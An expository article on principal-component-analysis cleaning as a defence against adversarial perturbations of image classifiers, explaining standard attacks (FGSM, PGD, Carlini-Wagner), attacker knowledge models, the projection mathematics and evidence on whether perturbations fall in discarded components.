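# PCA-based input cleaning as a defence against adversarial images, and the adaptive attacks on it

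## Adversarial images and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. For example, a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, correctly labels a photograph as a panda. An attacker then adds a faint pattern, and the classifier names a different animal, although a person still sees the same panda. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and reported that they could make such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the observation that two pictures can look identical to the human eye and receive different labels.

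One of the simplest of the many proposed defences cleans the image before it reaches the classifier. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which a collection of data varies most. The cleaning step keeps the part of the image that lies along those directions and discards the rest, in the hope of removing the attacker's pattern. How well this works depends a lot on what we assume the attacker knows.

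### The size of a perturbation

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the original image $x$, which is represented as a list of pixel values. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts the result, $x' = x + \delta$, as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the attacker's budget. A budget is necessary because an attacker could otherwise replace a picture of one animal with a picture of another, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

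Two measures of distance dominate the work on images:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm measures the overall change to the picture as a straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. An L∞ limit of $\epsilon$ therefore lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$.

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale this to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, about 0.031, lets each value move by up to eight steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Some papers write the same budget as "$\epsilon = 8$". The L2 and L∞ sizes of a change are only loosely related. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32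 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives an L2 change of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. Turning one value from fully off to fully on gives a smaller L2 change, exactly 1, but its L∞ change is about 32 times the budget.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why a 3% change can be enough, using only a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about $96m$, the same as moving 96 pixel values with average-sized weights across their whole range. Random noise of the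 same size isn't aligned with the weights, so most of its effects cancel, and the total typically changes by only about $1.7m$ if the weights are equal in size.

In practice, too, random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, until people could hardly read them (a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1). Half of the digits were still classified correctly. Perturbations designed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, caused it to misclassify every digit. A defence that tries to remove perturbations as if they were ordinary noise has to account for this difference.

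### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$. This is crude, because the slope at $x$ may not hold across the whole budget, but it is often enough against an undefended network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ordinary MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$.

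Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

$S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any image outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. This step is called projection, but it is unrelated to projecting an image onto principal components. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point near the image. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much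 better. The conjecture depends on the gradients being informative, and a defence can make them uninformative without removing any adversarial examples. Attackers can then use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the gradient with a smooth substitute for the step that causes the problem.

The third attack turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and do as much damage as they can within it, whereas Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. They minimise

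$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The second term stays positive as long as some other class outscores $t$, so it pulls the image towards the wrong label while the first term holds it close to the original. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two, and the attack finds a good value by repeated halving of an interval. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the search runs over a new variable $w$ with $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$. Setting $\kappa$ above zero demands that $t$ win by a margin, at the price of a larger perturbation. Seemingly minor choices matter here: Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. A weak attack can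 make a weak defence look good.

Evaluations with PGD state a budget and report the robust accuracy, the share of images the system still classifies correctly under that attack, alongside the clean accuracy, the share it classifies correctly with no attack. Evaluations with the Carlini-Wagner attack usually report the average distance between the original images and the adversarial images found. Robust accuracy and average distance, if anything, overstate the defence's robustness, because a better attack could lower the accuracy or find a closer image.

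### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need gradients, so the attacker needs a model to compute them on. An attacker without access to the target can compute the perturbation on a different model and apply it to the target. This is called transfer, and it often works. It can weaken the attack, though, as Mądry and colleagues found with a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under seven steps of PGD at 8/255 computed on the network itself. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a version with ordinary training.

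Transfer also depends on how far past the decision boundary the attacker pushes the image. Szegedy and colleagues looked for minimal perturbations, and the images they made for one small MNIST network caused only 6.6% errors on a slightly larger one. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples transfer from an undefended network to a defended one by raising the confidence parameter $\kappa$. This distance also matters for a cleaning step, since an image that is barely past the boundary may return to its original class after almost any alteration.

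Once a defence is in place, it matters whether the attacker knows about it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of attacker, in a scheme written for detectors that also fits PCA cleaning well. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know about the defence and computes the perturbation on the classifier alone. A limited-knowledge attacker knows that the system uses PCA and how it is set up, but doesn't have the exact components or the exact training data. This attacker can build a substitute. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes how to collect similar data, query the target for labels where possible, train a substitute model on the result and attack that model. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the matrix that does the cleaning.

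Other papers use different terms, and sometimes the same terms for different attackers. "Grey-box" is the least consistent. In *MagNet* (2017), which presents a defence of that name, it means an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) credits the term to *MagNet* but uses it for an attacker who knows the classifier and nothing about the defence. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017), which proposes PCA as a defence, uses the term "classifier mismatch". This attacker knows the training data and the original architecture, trains a copy without the defence, and attacks the copy.

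| What the attacker knows | Label in Carlini and Wagner | Labels elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | Zero-knowledge | "Classifier mismatch" (Bhagoji and colleagues); "grey-box" (Machado and colleagues) |
| Aware of it, without its parameters | Limited-knowledge | "Grey-box" (*MagNet*) |
| Fully informed | Perfect-knowledge | "White-box" (Bhagoji and colleagues; Machado and colleagues) |

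"Black-box" does not fit in any one row because papers define it differently. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses it for an attacker who is unaware of the defence. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), the black-box attacker, also called "zero-knowledge", has no inside information but can query the system and read its answers. Those answers come from the whole system, including the cleaning step, so this attacker works against the defence even without knowing it exists. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) reports that its best defence stops 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks, but readers need the paper's definitions to interpret these figures.

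Security researchers judge a defence by how well it resists a fully informed attacker. This practice comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle (1883) holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. PCA components are a poor secret by that standard. They summarise the statistics of a set of images, so someone with similar images can probably approximate them, and the defender cannot replace them at will.

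A general claim of robustness has to hold against white-box attackers, even if they are rare. Machado and colleagues think the white-box case is probably the least frequent in practice, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which real attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. Both points matter when judging the likely threat to a given product. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of malware detection on Android phones, accepts that attackers will seldom have the trained parameters but tests that case anyway, because it gives an upper bound on the damage. A defence that withstands an informed attacker also withstands less informed ones, but success against less informed attackers does not show that it would withstand an informed one.

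Tests with an unaware attacker are useful because a defence that fails them needs no further study. Carlini and colleagues consider passing them a bare minimum. They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this explicit in their 2017 paper, and discourage others from citing it in support of the zero-knowledge setting.

### Removing, detecting, desensitising

Some defences try to remove the perturbation, so that an unchanged classifier receives something close to the original image. Others try to detect it and refuse the input. MagNet does both. As *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) explains, a detector rejects suspicious images and a "reformer" cleans the rest. A detector need not recover the right label, but Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined once they targeted each one specifically. NIST now describes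 detecting adversarial examples as no easier than defending against them.

The third aim is to make the classifier itself less sensitive, so that the perturbation has little effect even if it isn't removed. The main example is adversarial training, which replaces ordinary training images with attacked ones that carry their correct labels, so that the network learns to classify those correctly too. This usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images. The CIFAR-10 architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

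PCA cleaning is purely a removal defence if the owner puts the projection in front of an existing classifier and changes nothing else. Bhagoji and colleagues also train a new classifier on transformed images, then transform every incoming image in the same way. They say the transformation can significantly change the resulting classifier. If such a system resists an attack better than the original did, the projection may have removed the perturbation, or the new classifier may react less to whatever gets through. A single robust accuracy for the whole system is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

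## How PCA cleaning works on an image

The defender computes the principal components of a set of ordinary images once, usually using the classifier's training images, and keeps the first $k$. The cleaning step then replaces each incoming image with the closest image that can be made by adding a weighted sum of those $k$ components to the average image of the set.

### From training images to a projection

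Let $d$ be the number of values in an image, which is 784 for an MNIST digit (28 × 28 pixels) and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training images. The procedure in Bhagoji and colleagues has six steps.

1. Average the training images pixel by pixel to get the mean image $\mu$, and subtract it from each of them. This is centring.
2. Form the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^\top$. It has one entry for every pair of pixels, positive if the two tend to be bright together and near zero if they have little to do with each other.
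3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions $u$ that the matrix only stretches: $Cu = \lambda u$. They stand at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the training images along $u$. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and scaled to length 1, they are the principal components.
4. Choose $k$ and put the first $k$ components side by side as the columns of a matrix $U_k$.
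5. For a new image $x$, subtract $\mu$ and compute the $k$ coefficients $z = U_k^\top (x - \mu)$, which measure how much of each component the image contains.
6. Rebuild the image: multiply each component by its coefficient, add the results and put the mean back.

Steps 5 and 6 together give the cleaned image $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + P(x - \mu), \qquad P = U_k U_k^\top.$$

Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, each with a mean of 0.5, that usually brighten and darken together. The first component is then $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which changes both pixels equally, and the second is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which brightens one and darkens the other. With $k = 1$, cleaning replaces both pixels with their average, so $(0.9, 0.7)$ becomes $(0.8, 0.8)$. This completely removes an attacker's perturbation of $(0.05, -0.05)$ but leaves one of $(0.05, 0.05)$ unchanged.

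The same holds for full-sized images. Putting $x + \delta$ into the formula gives

$$\mu + P(x + \delta - \mu) = \hat{x} + P\delta.$$

PCA cleaning removes the part of the perturbation that lies in the discarded components and passes the part in the retained subspace, $P\delta$, to the classifier unchanged. This split depends only on $\delta$ and $P$, not on the original image.

The average squared distance between a training image and its cleaned version equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. No other choice of $k$ directions gives a smaller average, by a 1936 theorem that *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) credits to Eckart and Young. PCA chooses its directions using only the training images, without class labels or adversarial examples, so it is optimal for reproducing images but not necessarily for classifying or defending them.

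### Choosing k by variance retained

The eigenvalues also provide the usual rule for choosing $k$. The share of variance retained is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d},$$

and "retain 95% of the variance" means taking the smallest $k$ for which this ratio reaches 0.95. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the typical thresholds.

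The resulting $k$ depends heavily on the data. The textbook's example, a set of simulated spectra, needs only 3, 5 and 9 components for the three thresholds. At the other extreme are points scattered at random through 1,000 dimensions, where no direction matters more than another. They would need roughly 950 components for 95%, according to *Chapter 8 – Dimensionality Reduction*, a notebook of sample code for a machine-learning book. Images fall in between. Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, counted the components for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing in the same 28 × 28 format:

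| Variance retained | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 23 | 34 | 53 | 103 | 281 | 458 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 65 | 319 | 619 |

Keeping 95% of the variance takes 103 of the 784 components on MNIST and 65 on Fashion-MNIST. Going from 95% to 99.9% takes another 355 components on MNIST and another 554 on Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST needs fewer components than MNIST at 95% but more at 99%, probably because a few broad outlines account for most of the differences between garments, while differences in fabric and trim are spread over hundreds of components.

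The CIFAR-10 photographs show the same pattern. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), the first 16 of the 3,072 components account for about 72% of the variance, the first 512 for about 98%, and the last 1,024 for 0.02%. Reaching 95% therefore takes between 16 and 512 components, at most a sixth of the total.

Published component counts don't always agree, even for the same images. For 99% on MNIST, Al-Najjar and Megyeri report 281 components and Bhagoji and colleagues report 331. The likely cause is centring. Bhagoji and colleagues used the PCA routine from the Python library scikit-learn, which subtracts the mean image automatically. Al-Najjar and Megyeri describe decomposing the matrix $X^\top X$, where each row of $X$ is an image, and mention no centring step. Without that step, the total includes the mean image as well as the variation around it, and the first component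 covers most of the mean. If the mean image made up 40% of the total, stopping at 95% would leave out 5 of the 60 percentage points that are real variance, so a defence described as retaining 95% would retain about 92% of the variance.

The counts at 95% fit this explanation. With scikit-learn's centring, *Chapter 8* gets 154 components for the MNIST training set, against 103 in Al-Najjar and Megyeri. The explanation is still an inference, since neither paper discusses the difference. A percentage alone doesn't fully specify a defence, so a paper should report $k$ as well.

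Many experiments don't use a variance threshold. Bhagoji and colleagues started from the 331 components that retain 99%, but most of their main MNIST results use 40 or 80, far fewer than the 154 that 95% requires. Describing their defence as "keeping nearly all of the variance" therefore understates how much of the picture it discards. Another approach is to try several values of $k$ and keep the one that performs best against some attack, but the choice then depends on that attack.

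Variance retained is also a poor guide to how much a classifier can learn from the image. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes training an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from only components 513 to 3,072. These components hold just 2% of the variance, but the network classified about 85% of the test images correctly. A network trained on only the first 16 components, which hold 72% of the variance, reached about 43%.

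### Why the discarded components are mostly fine detail

The first principal components of a photograph collection look like broad gradients of light and dark, and the last ones, which capture the least variance, look like fine ripples. The ripples have a higher spatial frequency, meaning that more light-dark cycles fit across the image. Two properties of photographs explain why low-variance components have high spatial frequencies.

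The first is that image statistics are about the same everywhere in the frame. Two neighbouring pixels are as closely related on the left of a picture as on the right. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, call this translation invariance or stationarity, and it forces the components to be waves. The proof is short for an endless row of pixels, the case that *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* works through. Let $\sigma(i - j)$ be the covariance of the pixels at positions $i$ and $j$, which depends only on the distance between them. Applying the covariance matrix to a wave of frequency $\omega$ gives

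$$\sum_j \sigma(i - j)\cos(\omega j + \varphi) = \Big(\sum_m \sigma(m)\cos(\omega m)\Big)\cos(\omega i + \varphi).$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by the number in the large brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is also the power of the images at frequency $\omega$, which is the average strength of that wave in them, so sorting components by variance is the same as sorting waves by power.

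Real images have edges, so the result holds only approximately for them. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* shows that the principal components of 400,000 patches of natural images, each 16 × 16 pixels, still look much like products of sine waves. The patches of a single hand-drawn tiger give similar waves, so their shape has nothing to do with photography. Torralba and Weiss measured the strength of 32 randomly chosen waves in each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found almost no correlation between the strengths of different waves, as the theory predicts.

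Photographs determine the order of the waves because power in a photograph falls steeply as frequency rises. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), a paper on image generation, fits a curve of $1/f^{2.05}$ to high-resolution natural images, where $f$ is the frequency. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an exponent close to −2 for 128 × 128 patches from a standard collection, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. At that rate, doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. The slow waves therefore come first in the list of components, and cleaning discards the fast ones near the end.

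Colour slightly changes the order of the components. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) applies PCA to colour pictures of objects, cropped and shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels. The first component separates dark pictures from bright ones and explains about 24% of the variance. Another contrasts orange with blue and explains 3.3%. The remaining components show increasingly high spatial frequencies.

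Unlike a photograph, random noise has a flat spectrum, as *Spectral Evolution Search* also shows, so it puts the same average energy into every component. Keeping 512 of the 3,072 components on CIFAR-10 would remove five sixths of the noise's energy but only 2% of the images' variance. The method appeals because it works so well against ordinary noise, but an attacker's perturbation need not be spread evenly across the components.

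MNIST is an exception to the frequency rule because pixel position matters. Its digits sit in the centre of the frame, and the border pixels are almost always black. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 components together carry less than $10^{-30}$ of the training variance and are concentrated on the border. Discarding them resets part of the border to its usual black rather than smoothing the digit.

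The rule can also fail when the defender computes the components from a single image. Suppose each row of pixels is one data point, and the photograph has a picket fence across its lower half. The lower rows share a rapid alternation of light and dark that the upper rows lack, so that alternation can become the first component despite its high frequency. The problem is milder when the data points are patches from all over one picture. As with the tiger, the components are still waves, but their order depends on that picture's textures.

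### Cost, and PCA on a single image

Bhagoji and colleagues estimate that finding the components, which is done once, takes on the order of $d^2n + d^3$ operations: $d^2n$ for the covariance matrix and $d^3$ for its eigenvectors. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, the two terms are about 37 billion and half a billion, which is little work for a desktop computer. Each image then takes about $dk$ multiplications to compute the coefficients and about as many to rebuild. With $k = 512$ on CIFAR-10, each step takes about 1.6 million.

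PCA is harder to apply to larger images. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 numbers. The covariance matrix for such images would have almost 23 billion entries, and $d^3$ is about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$. PCA also needs more images than dimensions for consistent estimates, according to *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, which cites recommended ratios of up to 100 to 1. *Chapter 8* demonstrates two shortcuts: a randomised method that is much faster when only the leading components matter, and an incremental method that reads the images in batches when they don't all fit in memory.

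In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) compute the components from a single image instead of a dataset. Their method, rowPCA, treats each row of the image as a data point, with the row's three colours joined end to end. A 224 × 224 colour image thus supplies 224 data points of 672 numbers each and yields 224 components. The method needs an image with many rows. To detect adversarial images, they rebuild the image from fewer and fewer components until the classifier changes its answer, and record how many components were left and how confident the classifier was. A second classifier uses those two numbers to judge whether the image is adversarial.

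Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, use single-image PCA for cleaning in two versions. One treats the rows of the image as data points, like rowPCA but separately for each colour channel, and keeps 36 components. The other cuts each channel into patches of 13 × 13 pixels and keeps 13 of the 169 components. They chose these values to perform best against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

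When PCA is computed from a single image, the defender has to repeat the eigenvector calculation for every input, though on much smaller matrices. More importantly, the components now come from the incoming image, including any perturbation. Adding $\delta$ therefore changes $P$ itself, so the perturbation no longer splits exactly into a removed part and a surviving part $P\delta$. A strong enough perturbation could even produce a leading component of its own. The defender also can't keep the components secret, because anyone who has the image and knows the settings can compute them.

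### What the classifier receives, and whether it is retrained

The defender can stop after step 5 and give the classifier the $k$ coefficients, or continue and give it the rebuilt image. Both contain the same information, since each can be computed from the other. Bhagoji and colleagues show that training a linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, on either form produces the same result. Training on the coefficients takes less computation because the input is shorter.

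The choice between coefficients and rebuilt images matters more for neural networks. A convolutional network looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, so it cannot make use of a list of coefficients, which has no spatial layout. Carlini and Wagner therefore tested the coefficient version only on a fully connected network, whose first layer assumes no spatial layout, and used rebuilt images for a convolutional one. An existing image classifier also needs the rebuilt image, because it expects $d$ numbers as input. Al-Najjar and Megyeri tested both forms on fully connected networks and recommend rebuilding as the more flexible option. Rebuilt pixel values can fall slightly below 0 or above 1, and if the software clips them back into range, the whole cleaning step is no longer exactly linear.

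Some defences clean images only at test time, while others also retrain the classifier. Shaham and colleagues put their cleaning in front of a publicly available network without changing its weights. The network loses some accuracy on unattacked images because it was not trained on smoothed ones. Bhagoji and colleagues retrain the classifier, as do Al-Najjar and Megyeri, who build the projection into the network as a fixed first layer and train the layers after it.

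A linear classifier computes $w^\top x$. With the projection in front, it computes $w^\top P x$ plus a constant, so its weights in the discarded directions no longer affect the output and its weights in the retained subspace stay the same. Retraining changes the retained weights too. In principle, a network could learn to ignore the low-variance directions on its own, but Bhagoji and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because ordinary training optimises for accuracy and not robustness.

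| | Source of the components | Components kept | Classifier receives | Retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | Training set | 10 to 331 of 784 (MNIST) | Coefficients or rebuilt image | Yes |
| Al-Najjar and Megyeri | Training set | 16 to 458 of 784 (MNIST) | Coefficients or rebuilt image | Yes |
| Shaham and colleagues, rows | Each image, by colour channel | 36 | Rebuilt image | No |
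| Shaham and colleagues, patches | Each image, by colour channel | 13 of 169 | Rebuilt image | No |
| Jere and colleagues | Each image, colours joined | 224 and downwards | A series of rebuilt images | No |

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried "anti-whitening", which keeps every component but multiplies each coefficient by $\lambda_i^{c/2}$, where the defender chooses $c$. This shrinks low-variance components relative to the others, so the classifier can use them only by giving them very large weights, which training tends to discourage. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses sparse PCA, in which each component involves only some of the pixels, and describes its use against adversarial attacks as largely unexplored.

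PCA on photographs approximates low-pass filtering, which splits the image into waves and suppresses those above a chosen frequency. Low-pass filtering needs no training images. JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into waves and rounds the waves' strengths to coarse steps, which sets many of the high-frequency waves to zero.

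## Whether adversarial noise lies in the discarded components

The case for PCA cleaning has three premises:

1. The discarded components carry little of the picture.
2. Adversarial perturbations lie mainly in the discarded components.
3. The classifier does not need the discarded components.

If all three are true, cleaning removes most of the attack with almost no downside. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020), which proposes a PCA-based detector, gives the intuition that an attacker has to put the noise outside the leading components because people would notice changes to those. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* describes projection as a way to discard "non-robust directions", in which a small change can alter the classifier's output.

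The premise about the picture is the safest. A defender who keeps 99% of the variance loses 1% of it on average, although an image with unusual fine texture may lose more. The premises about the noise and the classifier are harder to reconcile. If the classifier ignored the discarded components, changing them could not alter its prediction, so an attacker would gain nothing by concentrating noise there. The argument is consistent only if the classifier uses these components but would lose little accuracy without them.

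### Variance retained and the noise that survives

The defender computes the variance retained from ordinary images, so the figure contains no information about perturbations. What matters for the defence is the share of the perturbation's energy (its squared L2 length) that gets through the cleaning:

$$s = \frac{\|P\delta\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

Random noise has the same average energy in every component, so keeping $k$ of $d$ components keeps an expected $k/d$ of the noise's energy. Bhagoji and colleagues kept 331 of MNIST's 784 components to retain 99% of the variance. That many components would keep 42% of the noise's energy, or about 65% of its $\ell_2$ norm. Keeping 40 components would reduce the share of energy to 5%.

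The share $s$ of a perturbation $\delta$ that lies in the discarded components can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which components the attacker chooses to perturb. The size of the budget doesn't change this range, because scaling $\delta$ leaves $s$ unchanged.

The share of a perturbation's energy that survives cleaning, $s$, also understates the harm an informed attacker can still do. Take a linear classifier with score $w^\top x$. The most damaging perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points along $w$ and changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$. After cleaning, it changes the score by only $s\epsilon\|w\|$. An attacker who knows about the projection $P$ can instead point a perturbation of the same length along $Pw$, which changes the score by $\sqrt{s}\,\epsilon\|w\|$ even after cleaning. If 96% of the original perturbation's energy lay in the discarded components, then $s = 0.04$.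 The original attack would keep 4% of its effect after cleaning, while the redirected attack would keep 20%, five times as much.

### Why low-variance directions can be sensitive

The best argument that perturbations favour the discarded components comes from Bhagoji and colleagues. It starts from a linear classifier and rewrites its score in terms of the principal components:

$$w^\top (x - \mu) = \sum_i a_i z_i,$$

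where $z_i$ is the image's coefficient on component $i$ and $a_i$ is the classifier's weight on it. Across ordinary images $z_i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, so component $i$ typically moves the score by about $|a_i|\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. For two components to have the same influence, their weights must be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. In other words, a classifier that wants to use a faint signal has to amplify it. The strongest L2 attack on a linear classifier is a multiple of $w$, so the attacker benefits from the same amplification.

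Suppose there are only two components, with variances 99 and 1, and both influence the classifier equally. Their weights are then in the ratio $1/\sqrt{99}$ to 1, and the attack's energy, which is proportional to the square of the weights, is split between them in the ratio 1 to 99. Dropping the lower-variance component keeps 99% of the variance and removes 99% of the perturbation's energy, but it also removes one of the two signals the classifier uses. Bhagoji and colleagues accept that the classifier loses some information but argue that the attacker loses far more. They report that accuracy falls by about 0.5–2% in most of their experiments.

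Bhagoji and colleagues checked the prediction on a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST. Many components with very low variance did have large weights, and the weights tended to shrink as the variance grew. The first component was an exception, with the largest weight of all. They explain that it is strongly aligned with the difference between the average images of the classes, which makes it by far the most useful component for classification. It is also the only component that PCA cleaning keeps for every value of $k$, so the attacker can still alter the component to which the classifier is most sensitive.

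The argument applies only to components that help with classification. Low variance alone doesn't give a component a large weight, and support vector machines penalise large weights, so a component that contributes nothing should get a weight near zero. Bhagoji and colleagues describe a general trend among the useful components, and it may have many exceptions.

Neural networks are a further step away, because they have no single weight vector. For a small enough perturbation, however, a network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights depend on the image. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, use this to derive the shortest perturbation that makes a rival class overtake the correct one:

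$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Here $m$ is the correct class's score minus its rival's, and $w$ is the difference between the gradients of the two scores. The formula is the same as for a linear classifier, but it does not link $w$ to low-variance components. Whether the $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ trend also holds for a network depends on what the network has learned. Bhagoji and colleagues present the trend as an intuition for networks.

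Liu and colleagues also call adversarial perturbations "low-rank", meaning that they use few directions, unlike random noise. They reason that a network with $C$ classes has $C$ score gradients at any one image, and that each step of a gradient attack is a combination of them. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection usually used as a 1,000-class benchmark, there are at most 1,000 such directions out of 150,528 at the common input size. They also measured how attacks changed the singular values of 1,000 images, which describe how strongly an image contains each of a set of simple patterns derived from that image. About 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet were close to zero. Low rank alone does not support PCA cleaning, because the directions come from the classifier's gradients and could lie among either the retained or the discarded components.

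### Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding, and the border of MNIST

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) provides the main empirical support for the claim. It reports that adversarial images put abnormal weight on late principal components, and it uses this to build a detector. The detector first "whitens" an image by dividing the coefficient on each component by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so that all components vary equally across ordinary images. It then computes the variance among that image's late coefficients. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the coefficients from the 700th onwards for MNIST, from the 2,500th for CIFAR-10, and from the 10,000th for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

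The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Against FGSM it scored 100% on all three datasets. Against an iterative attack with smaller steps it scored 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

These scores are impressive, but whitening affects how to interpret them. Dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ magnifies the late components, where ordinary images have almost no variance. After whitening, a perturbation with equal energy in every component would appear concentrated in the late components, as would random noise. The experiment shows that adversarial images have unusually large late coefficients compared with clean images. It does not show that most of the perturbation lies in those components, which PCA cleaning requires.

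Carlini and Wagner repeated the comparison on MNIST with their own attack. They averaged the absolute value of each coefficient over clean images and over the nearest adversarial examples. As Hendrycks and Gimpel had found, the averages differed substantially in the late components but not in the leading ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the black border around the digits, where a typical attack makes some pixels slightly positive. Those pixels dominate the last 74 components, which hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance.

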